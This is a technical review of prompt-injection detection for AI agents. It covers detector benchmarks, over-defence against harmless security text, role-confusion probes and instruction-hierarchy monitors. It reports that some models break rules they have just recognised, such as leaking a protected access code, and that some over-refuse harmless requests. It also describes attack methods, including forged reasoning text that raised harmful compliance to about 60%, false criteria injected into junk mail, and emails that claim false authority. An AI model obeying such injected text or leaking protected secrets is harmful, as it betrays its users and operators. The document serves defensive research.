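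None of these detectors flagged a harmless query at the default threshold. Reasoning raised Gemma's recall from 67% to 83%, about the same as Clef-Flash-9B's. But lowering the threshold for Gemma's one-token answer raised recall to 97% with no extra time per query. The one-token scores already separated most attacks from harmless queries, and the default threshold was too high. A 1% false positive rate amounts to only one or two of the 150 harmless queries, so the tuned figures are approximate.

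Gemma ranked the inputs less well when it reasoned and then wrote a probability than when it gave a one-token answer, and less well than the best decision models. This may be largely due to the written probability. A model tends to write the same few numbers, so many inputs tie and there are few useful places to set a threshold. Reasoning did help when Gemma wrote a probability, since its ranking was even worse when it wrote one without reasoning first.

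Reasoning also took much longer. Part of Gemma's 52 seconds came from a memory problem in Delaunay's setup, but the median was still 9.3 seconds once the whole model ran on the graphics processor.

Qwen's result was worse for a different reason. Delaunay allowed each model 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and Qwen ran out before reaching a verdict on 63 of the 300 queries. The software counted unfinished answers as "harmless", but 59 of those 63 queries were attacks. Qwen was right on 97% of the queries it finished, but the unfinished ones reduced its overall recall to 55%.

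The default verdict accounted for most of the difference. If the software had counted unfinished answers as attacks, Qwen would have flagged 142 of the 150 attacks, or 95%, and only 4 of the 150 harmless queries. Delaunay recommends testing this policy, along with larger allowances. The policy could cause more false alarms in a mailbox, where a long but harmless email might also use up the allowance. Still, an operator who uses a reasoning judge needs to decide in advance how to handle unfinished answers, and passing the email on is dangerous.

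### Size, training and reasoning

The small ready-made classifiers did badly on both the web pages and the chatbot prompts, where general models caught most attacks without special training. Sonnet 4.5 caught 86% of the web injections with its reasoning turned off, so its lead over Prompt Guard 2 must come from its size, training or more detailed prompt rather than from reasoning.

The evidence also doesn't establish that classifiers are better than reasoning judges. BrowseSafe beat the judges, but unlike them, it had trained on the benchmark's own pages. The best decision models matched or beat the reasoning judges in Delaunay's test, but their developers had trained them specifically for this kind of decision.

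Comparisons that change only one factor are more informative. Size seems to matter among models with similar training. In Delaunay's test, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Tev1 caught 11% of attacks at the default threshold and the 4-billion version caught 73%. But size can't be decisive, because a 0.8-billion-parameter detector with the right training beat GPT-6 Astra on web pages, and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the 20-billion version on BrowseSafe-Bench.

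Tev1-4B is built on Qwen3.5-4B and trained for decisions. With one-token answers, Qwen caught 52% of attacks at the default threshold, while Tev1 caught 73%. With tuned thresholds, Qwen caught 95% and Tev1 caught 96%, so the training mainly made the default threshold work better.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives mixed results. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini raised far fewer false alarms, and Gemma4-8B caught more attacks at its default threshold. Haiku 4.5 didn't improve, and GovTech's judges got slightly worse when built-in reasoning was added to their fixed steps. Reasoning seems to help a general model most when its answers without reasoning are badly calibrated, but adjusting a threshold would also help in those cases.

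*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning can make a detector more accurate overall but worse at low false positive rates. The study tested models with and without reasoning on two tasks related to injection detection, which were detecting unsafe content and detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but for a Llama model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, it cut recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

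In this study, the software read the probability from the model's output even after reasoning, so numbers written by the model can't explain the drop. The drop occurred because reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, a model gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. If many harmless inputs score that high, a threshold high enough to let them through will also let through many real attacks.

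The effect wasn't universal. On a set of questions about Covid, reasoning raised another model's recall from 26.6% to 70.6% at the same false positive rate, because that model made few false accusations there. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. On the other sets, averaging generally did about as well as the better of the two modes, but it requires running the model twice.

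## Do detectors recognise attacks or only their wording?

The detectors that did best on Perplexity's web pages had trained on pages from the same collection. They may have learned what makes a text an injection, or only what the injections in that collection look like. An operator can't tell which from the score. The difference matters because real mail never quite matches the training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

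### Holding out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on familiar data. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include injections in emails and tool results, but also jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password and plain requests for harmful content. The main detectors were activation probes, which read a language model's internal activity.

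The usual test, cross-validation, pools all the datasets, trains the probe on four-fifths of the samples and tests it on the rest. The training data therefore includes samples from every dataset used in the test. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in this stricter one. It fell by 0.080 for a probe on Gemma-3-27B and by more than 0.15 for probes on two small Qwen models.

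The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on new samples from four of the datasets, with and without training on other samples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Trained on it | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
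| SafeGuard | 30% attacks, 70% harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row is the closest to the inbox example. All of these emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe was not trained on Enron emails. At that rate, an agent summarising 50 ordinary emails would get about nine false alarms.

A probe can do well in the usual test by recognising which dataset a sample came from. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe that detects the layout of an Enron email can label the sample harmless regardless of any instructions in it. The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a sample's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

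To find out which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after retraining without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

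A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing has a retention near 1. If a feature's weight drops from 10 to 2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.2, and most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%).

These percentages depend on the cutoff. On Llama, the share ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the probe's AUROC, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance. Some of the fall probably has a simpler cause, a lack of relevant training examples. Mosscap, for example, supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so a probe trained without it has very few to learn from.

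The problem is hard to fix, whatever its cause. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions in the model's activity that identify a dataset. None raised accuracy on datasets left out of training by more than 0.7 percentage points. Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama but none on the smallest Qwen model.

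### Two text classifiers with opposite failures

Fomin also ran the ready-made classifiers from Protect AI and deepset on the same collection. The Protect AI classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless samples but caught only 8% of indirect injections. The deepset classifier caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless samples, which makes it useless as a filter.

deepset's result fits its narrow training data, from which a classifier could easily learn that anything other than a question or keyword search is an attack. Protect AI's result is more surprising, given the near-perfect recall on its model card. The same classifier caught 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's test and 40% in GovTech's. The tests count different things as attacks, and Fomin had to flatten conversations into plain text with role labels, which may have hurt both classifiers. Still, an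 operator who read only the model card would have little idea how the classifier would do on a mailbox.

### The threshold inside a judge's prompt

A general model used as a judge hasn't been trained for the job on a particular collection of injections, so it should depend less on what past attacks looked like. But its answers depend on how the operator words the question. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts and tested each on about 10,000 texts from three datasets of indirect injections and three of harmless text. The last row shows the probe's results on datasets it wasn't trained on.

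| Detector | Recall on indirect injections | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Activation probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The "security analyst" prompt flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, one of the injection datasets, so it would block nearly all legitimate email. In a test that contained only attacks, these false alarms would not appear and the prompt would seem very effective.

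The prompt works partly as a threshold. A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" gives whichever answer its model considers more likely. For an input $x$, let

$$s(x) = \ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x)}{P(\text{safe} \mid x)}$$

under the basic prompt, so the judge flags $x$ when $s(x) > 0$. Suppose a sterner prompt raises this quantity by the same amount $c$ for every input. The judge now flags $x$ when $s(x) + c > 0$, which is the same as $s(x) > -c$. The operator has lowered the threshold from 0 to $-c$ without choosing $c$ or knowing its size. With a classifier, the operator can at least see the threshold and set it on ordinary traffic.

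A prompt can also make a judge better at telling attacks from harmless text. Naming indirect injection in the prompt raised recall and lowered the false positive rate, and a change of threshold can't do both. To separate this improvement from a shift in threshold, an operator has to compare prompts at the same false positive rate. This is possible if the software can read the probabilities of the two answers, as Delaunay's did for one-token answers, but many commercial models don't make them available. The comparison is harder with a reasoning judge because its scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1.

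Fomin's judge is a small model, and stronger judges may be more consistent. AgentWatcher's fine-tuned judge performed about equally well with several sets of rules. Fomin also prompted the judge to reason first, but its output on the attacks always ended before the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to wording.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

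Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether they can ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI's classifier labelled the question an injection, and most of its attention weight fell on the word "ignore".

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of these words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. Li and Liu checked all 339 sentences by hand, so any that a detector flags is a false alarm.

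The next table shows the false alarms alongside the share of attacks each detector caught in two other datasets. Lakera Guard is a commercial detector. Li and Liu built PIGuard, which they first called InjecGuard and renamed in *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
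| Protect AI | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o did much better than most of the classifiers, but Wu and Maslowski's results with Gemma showed that suspicious words can also mislead general models.

PIGuard nearly matched GPT-4o and took 15 milliseconds per input, compared with GPT-4o's eight seconds. Li and Liu first trained an initial version and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while recall rose slightly.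 A more general method for suppressing shortcuts cut false alarms by about as much, but lowered recall by ten points.

The same model wrote the training sentences and the NotInject sentences in much the same way, although the training sentences didn't come from NotInject. The test therefore shows that PIGuard can handle suspicious words in sentences of that style, but real users may write differently.

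In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words themselves cause the false alarms by removing the suspicious words from the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three of them. The table also gives the share of ordinary harmless prompts from other datasets that each detector flagged. FMOPS is another open text classifier.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | NotInject, three suspicious words | Same sentences, words removed |
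|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words more than halved Protect AI's false alarms and nearly eliminated Prompt Guard 2's. The deepset classifier flagged almost everything either way, so these words can't be its main problem. Li, Yu and colleagues write that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. But for the separate detectors, that figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which contain different prompts, and the NotInject sentences have three trigger words each. The removal test better isolates the effect of the words, and the largest effect it found was 30 percentage points.

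Lakera Guard's results are also inconsistent with Li and Liu's. Flagging 58.5% of a third of NotInject means flagging at least 19.5% of the whole set, but Li and Liu found that it flagged 12.4%. Lakera Guard is a closed service, so its operator may have changed it between the two tests.

Newer detectors wrongly flag fewer NotInject sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the general safety model Granite flagged 10.6% of the sentences with three suspicious words, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and WildGuard 2.7%, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Operators also need a detector to catch attacks, however. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the sentences in Li and Liu's test, but it missed 72% of the attacks.

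### Harmless text from real conversations

Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from public collections of conversations and instructions. Authors wrote another 600 following fixed guidelines, in categories such as security education and guardrail design. A second annotator, who didn't know the original labels, judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless and agreed with the original label in all but one case.

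Despite its near-perfect F1 score on ordinary test data, their fine-tuned DeBERTa detector flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the specially written ones. Every prompt is about a topic likely to cause false positives, so these figures don't estimate the false positive rate on everyday traffic, but they are a reasonable warning for a company whose employees often email each other about security.

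Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. About a third of the harmless prompts scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, with five training runs of each, and found none that kept the F1 score above 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. At best, the DeBERTa detector flagged an average of 23%.

Shire and Kim then tried the usual remedy of adding harmless examples with security vocabulary to the training data, 419 in all. False alarms on the specially written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts they went from 31.4% to 31.0%, well within the variation between training runs. Using more or fewer of the added examples made no clear difference. The detector seems to have learned to recognise specially written prompts, since the added examples were much more like those than like the public prompts.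 Shire and Kim didn't test examples drawn from real conversations, which might work better. The difference in results between the two sets of prompts is a good reason to be cautious about PIGuard's results on NotInject.

Vocabulary explains some of the errors. One of the three detectors is a model based on word counts, so Shire and Kim could inspect its weights. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" counted heavily towards classifying a text as an attack. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

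Sentence structure had a separate effect. Among the public prompts, the DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of those with explicit instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to act as a character, and 25% of the rest. Shire and Kim also altered some of the harmless security prompts by wrapping them in JSON, padding them with other text, or adding an official-sounding line at the start. The detector flagged 81% of these altered versions, compared with 38% of the original set. An agent's tools return a lot of harmless text in formats like these.

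### Models trained to resist injections

Agents trained to resist attacks can also learn shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two training methods that teach a model to follow instructions in one marked part of its input and not in the rest. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in a single prompt and counted how often the model refused each. Without either method, Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. SecAlign raised refusals of the second question to 34% in Llama 3 and 90% in Mistral.

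Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the attack often comes late in the input. A model can reduce its training loss by learning to distrust whatever comes last, without learning anything about who wrote it. Suspicious words had less consistent effects. After SecAlign training, Llama 3 flagged 16% of the NotInject sentences with three such words, up from 7%, while Mistral flagged none.

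Neither method trains a model to reason explicitly about authority, so the newer training by Zheng and colleagues or Guo and colleagues may not have the same flaw. Still, these results show that a high rate of resisted attacks is weak evidence that a model understands why it should resist them.

### Instructions the user wants followed

Some harmless text contains instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that removes injected instructions from a document before the agent reads it. In one error, the filter deleted cooking instructions from a recipe file after a user had asked an agent to copy the recipe's ingredients to a shopping list.

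*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) attributes such errors to how researchers define the task. Most detectors learn to separate text with instructions from text without them, and most benchmarks contain only harmful instructions and plain information. A detector that flags every instruction can get a perfect score on such a benchmark, but it would also flag a grammar tool that advises a writing assistant to use the active voice.

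Their detector instead sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instructions. It measures how much attention the tokens of a tool result give to the tokens of the user's request, which is information a text-only classifier lacks. With three classes, it also found conflicting instructions better than a version that only separated them from everything else. Jia and colleagues argue that instructions for and against the user's task often use similar words, and that the extra class forces the detector to learn the difference.

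Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested detectors on emails with no suspicious vocabulary. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send an acknowledgement, and the other says only that an automatic reply would be fine. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had to pick out the versions that claimed authority, and their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This result is expected given Meta's narrow definition of an attack, but it confirms that these detectors can't identify an email whose only fault is a false claim.

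Whether the agent should reply depends on the user's request in any case. When the user wanted only a summary, Llama-3.3-70B could see that request but still replied in 54% of cases with the claim of authority and 50% without it, so the claim made little difference. A version trained with SecAlign replied more than 85% of the time. The system prompt in this test allowed actions that agreed with verifiable company policy, which left some room for interpretation, but the models plainly weren't keeping to the user's request.

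In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that measure which text influenced an agent's action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and gives her account number. The transfer then depends mostly on the user's request. But if the agent has to look the number up, the transfer also depends on a tool result, even though the user has authorised the same payment. If an attack redirects the money to Mallory, that transfer also depends on outside text.

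The researchers built 24 cases of this kind and scored them with a method modelled on a published defence, CausalArmor. The software removes the user's request and measures how much less likely the action becomes, then does the same with the outside text. The score is the difference,

$$m = s_{\text{user}} - s_{\text{outside}},$$

where each $s$ is the support that the action loses. A low score looks like an attack. Moving the account number from the user's request to a tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 when Llama did the scoring and 1.01 when Gemma did. Changing the authorised action to an unauthorised one lowered it by only about half as much on average. The score does contain information about attacks, but where a harmless detail came from affects it more than whether the user authorised the action. With the threshold set so that no authorised action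 was flagged, the method caught 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

AgentWatcher follows this kind of measurement with a judge's verdict. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of the 24 authorised ones, which is decent evidence that the judge responds to authority as well as influence. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind. Some flags on authorised actions may be correct by AgentWatcher's own standard, which counts injections even if the agent ignores them. But the software then cancels the action, so the user's legitimate payment doesn't go through because someone else tried to redirect it.

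In a separate test on 200 inputs, Ahad and colleagues found that AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero but also reduced the share of completed tasks from 60% to 28%. AgentWatcher's developers had reported almost no drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo. One possible reason is that the software in the newer test also deleted earlier tool results after each flag, so the agent had to start again without them.

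An agent can still complete its task after a defence blocks one of its actions. AttriGuard, another defence, checks whether the agent would still propose the same action if outside text had less control over it. On the 24 cases, it blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones (47% against 36%), though the difference is within the margin of error. But when Ahad and colleagues let agents carry on after a block in 14 realistic tasks with contradictory outside text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 24% of runs to 3%. The outcome the user wanted became no less common, because the agent often returned to the authorised action after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised one.

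The accountant's request is harder than any of these 24 cases because the user has let an email determine what action to take. The outside text therefore legitimately supplies the instruction as well as the details. A detector can approve that instruction only if it can establish that the accountant wrote the email.

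## Can a model tell who is speaking?

An agent can't judge whether the accountant's email has authority unless it keeps track of which words came from the email, which came from the user and which it wrote itself. The surrounding software marks each source with role tags. Reasoning about where text came from works only if the model's internal activity reflects those tags, but Ye and colleagues found that it often reflects the style of the text instead.

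An agent asked to send a user's tax file to a stranger could refuse for two different reasons. It might notice that the request arrived in a tool result and treat it as information, whatever the wording. Or it might recognise a request for private files as a common attack. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until someone writes an attack unlike those in its training data, which an agent relying on recognition may miss. Such an agent also has to be wary of the user, even though the user may have a good reason to send the same file.

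### Measuring the role a model assigns to text

A role probe is an activation probe that estimates which role a model assigns to each token. To create training data, Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage inside five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words are identical in all five versions, so the probe can learn only the effect of the tag. Ordinary conversations are poor training data because text inside user tags usually also reads like a user's question, so the probe could learn to rely on either the tag or the writing style.

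Like the other activation probes, this one is a linear readout of the model's internal vector, but it gives each token five probabilities, one for each role. A token's reasoning, user and tool scores are the probabilities of those roles.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they then put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

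A larger test more closely resembles the case of the stranger's email. The researchers put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, where an agent would normally find the text of an email or a web page. On four open models, the average user score of these messages stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score stayed below 20%, so the scores mostly followed the style of the text rather than the tag.

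The operator's own instructions have a related weakness. A token's system score falls with its distance from the start of the input, and inserting extra system tags doesn't raise the score. A rule about outside emails may therefore carry less weight at the end of a long system message than at the beginning.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between roles dissolve inside the model, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. The probe found a pattern of activity that tags produce, and style produces much the same pattern. The model might still record the true tag in another way that the probe does not detect. In a separate agent test, one of the four models, gpt-oss-120b, followed at most 2% of ordinary injections, even though it represented ordinary user messages placed in tool results mostly as user text. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack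 patterns, but partial use of the tags would also explain it.

### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Developers train a model to act on the conclusions of its own reasoning. If the model identifies that reasoning by its style, it should also act on outside text in the same style. Ye and colleagues tested this on agents that could run commands and had access to a file of secrets. Each agent was asked to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload the file. The attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. When the page also contained imitation reasoning in favour of the upload, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model.

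The same method worked in chat tests, where the user was the attacker and asked for help with something harmful. Under ordinary conditions, six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with 0–4% of the 313 requests. With imitation reasoning, average compliance rose to about 60%, ranging from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% on three of the others.

The chat tests also measured the effects of the imitation's style and argument separately. When another language model rewrote the false reasoning to keep its argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the right style worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The role probes gave consistent results. The imitation had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning, and rewriting it reduced the score to 29%.

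To study ordinary injections against agents, the researchers kept one harmful command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions claimed that the command came from the user. These made up 24% of the versions but all of the top 5% by user score, so claiming a source was enough to change how the model represented the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The user score also predicted success among versions that made the same claim. This makes role confusion a more convincing explanation than the possibility that the surrounding text made the command more persuasive in ways unrelated to roles.

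Tags can matter more than these results suggest. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found that text in a model's own reasoning style hijacked an agent in up to 50% of runs with imitation thinking tags, but in at most 10% without them. The same request in a user's style never hijacked the agent.

Developers could train models to distrust any text that resembles reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that this would be self-defeating, because a model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from a copy would have to distrust both. They suggest using role probes as detectors instead. The software tags each passage with a role, which can be compared with the role the probe detects. A tool result that the model represents as user text or as its own reasoning is a warning sign. The role probe in Gupta and Tembey's comparison was useful for this, but not reliable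 enough to use alone.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

A model can also attribute every message correctly and still obey the wrong one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the work into three steps: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving conflicts between them, and producing a response that carries out the result. If $I$ is the set of instructions in the input, the model should follow

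$$A = I \setminus \{\, i \in I : \text{some higher-ranked } j \in I \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}.$$

They count an instruction as conflicting if it goes beyond what a higher-ranked party has authorised, as the stranger's request for the tax file does.

Suppose the operator has also told the agent never to send files to outside addresses. The agent fails at identification if its reasoning never mentions this rule. It fails at resolving the conflict if it considers the rule but gives the email priority, perhaps because it thinks the request came from the user. It fails at the last step if it concludes that it mustn't send the file, then sends it.

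Kariyappa and Suh looked for these failures in conflicts between a system message and a later user message. They inserted zero, four or eight rounds of harmless, unrelated conversation between the two. Whenever a response broke the system message's rule, an evaluator model read the reasoning and recorded the first step that failed.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer. On rules about the form of the answer, such as word counts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed to resolve the conflict when the two conflicting messages were adjacent. After more rounds of conversation, it increasingly failed to identify the rule. On tasks that involved protecting secrets, Qwen mainly failed to resolve conflicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often reached the right conclusion and then didn't act on it. In one such case, a model noted that its response must not contain a secret access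 code, then described its instructions in pseudocode that included the code.

These results don't show how often role confusion was the cause, because misattributing a source is counted together with other errors in resolving a conflict. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of the computation that produced the response. Still, the results are a reason not to treat good reasoning about authority as proof of safe behaviour.

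The same models did much better when they only had to look for a conflict. In one test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the last user message asked for a response in French. With one round of conversation in between, 61.7% of responses were in English, but with eight rounds, none were. When Kariyappa and Suh instead asked Gemma only whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right, even in the longest conversations. It was equally good at recognising that a finished response had broken the rule.

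They built two monitors that use this ability. The input monitor runs a second copy of the model, which checks for conflicts while the first copy drafts its response. If the second copy finds one, the software discards the draft, adds a warning to the input and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On harmless requests, the input monitor added 17% to the median response time and the output monitor added 48%.

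Across three models, the output monitor reduced violations of the rules about form by 81–99%. With Gemma, both monitors reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 3.69% to zero without making the agent less useful. Secrets were harder to protect with Sonnet 4.6, partly because the monitor often approved refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

Kariyappa and Suh also used an attacker that could revise each message up to eight times. The input monitor reduced the attacker's success by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor detected the conflict, but the model went ahead despite the warning. Software that blocked the request at that point would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, but it would also have ended the task. The output monitor approved many of the responses that broke the rules.

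### Changing the criteria for a decision

An injection doesn't have to contain an instruction. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, studied injected text that supplies false criteria for a decision the user asked for. Suppose the user asks an agent to pick out the junk mail, and one junk email includes a definition of junk too narrow to cover that email. Nothing in the email tells the agent to do a different task or to choose a particular label. The agent carries out the user's task using the sender's definition and leaves the email in the inbox.

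Liu and colleagues tested this on the tasks of detecting spam emails, toxic comments, and negative film reviews. Their injected passages gave false criteria and then appeared to apply them carefully to the text. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one. The next table gives success rates on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with no defence and with an added instruction meant to protect against injections. The conventional attack combines several common ways of redirecting a model to a different task.

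| Task | False criteria, no defence | False criteria, protective instruction | Conventional attack, no defence | Conventional attack, protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 92.7% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 64.2% |
| Toxic comments | 89.9% | 85.4% | 55.2% | 7.5% |
| Negative reviews | 78.2% | 77.4% | 13.8% | 1.8% |

The protective instruction did little against false criteria, presumably because the injected text contained no competing task for the model to ignore. A different conventional attack, which gradually steered the model to a new topic, was stronger and succeeded every time with or without the instruction. Qwen3-4B is evidently easy to mislead, so the drop between columns is more informative than the rates themselves.

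Imitation reasoning also contributed a good deal to the attack's success here. When Liu and colleagues kept the false criteria but left out the passage that appeared to apply them, the attack's success rate without a defence fell to 59.2% on emails and 35.3% on reviews.

Correct role tags wouldn't be enough in a case like this. An agent is supposed to use tool results as information, and a passage about what counts as junk looks like information. The agent has to recognise that the sender has no authority to define junk for the user. A defence that looks for a departure from the user's task will miss the attack, and Liu and colleagues report that the attack can also succeed against models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. An agent that reasons about authority could still catch it, but only if it checks who supplied the criteria for its decision as well as who gave the instruction.

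### Does more reasoning help?

Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunities to notice a false claim or a missing authorisation, but it is less clear whether the model uses them. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied a simpler decision, whether to refuse a request, by testing four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

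A linear probe on the first token of a model's reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token itself was a poor predictor, so the signal came from the internal vector the model had computed after reading the prompt. This result alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because many prompts are easy enough for a model to get right immediately.

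Ri and colleagues then tested whether later reasoning changes the outcome. They cut each piece of reasoning off after a fifth of its length and generated eight responses from that point. If $q$ is the share of those responses that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model, while eight coin flips would average 0.875. The reasoning sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying, but 71–92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the response.

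Comparing the same models with reasoning on and off gives the most direct evidence. For 70–97% of the prompts, depending on the model and type of prompt, most responses had the same outcome in both settings. With reasoning on, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three of the models tended to accept more requests of both kinds, and gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

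These tests used fairly small models, contained no injections, and gave the models no competing sources to compare. Zheng and colleagues got more encouraging results on tasks that did involve sources. A hint to reason about priority helped at least one model a great deal, so the subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

Developers publish some figures for injections in system cards, their reports on tests of a new model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares models that operate a computer through its screen. Its table gives the success rate of a single attack with and without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for longer written reasoning.

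| Model | With extended thinking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |

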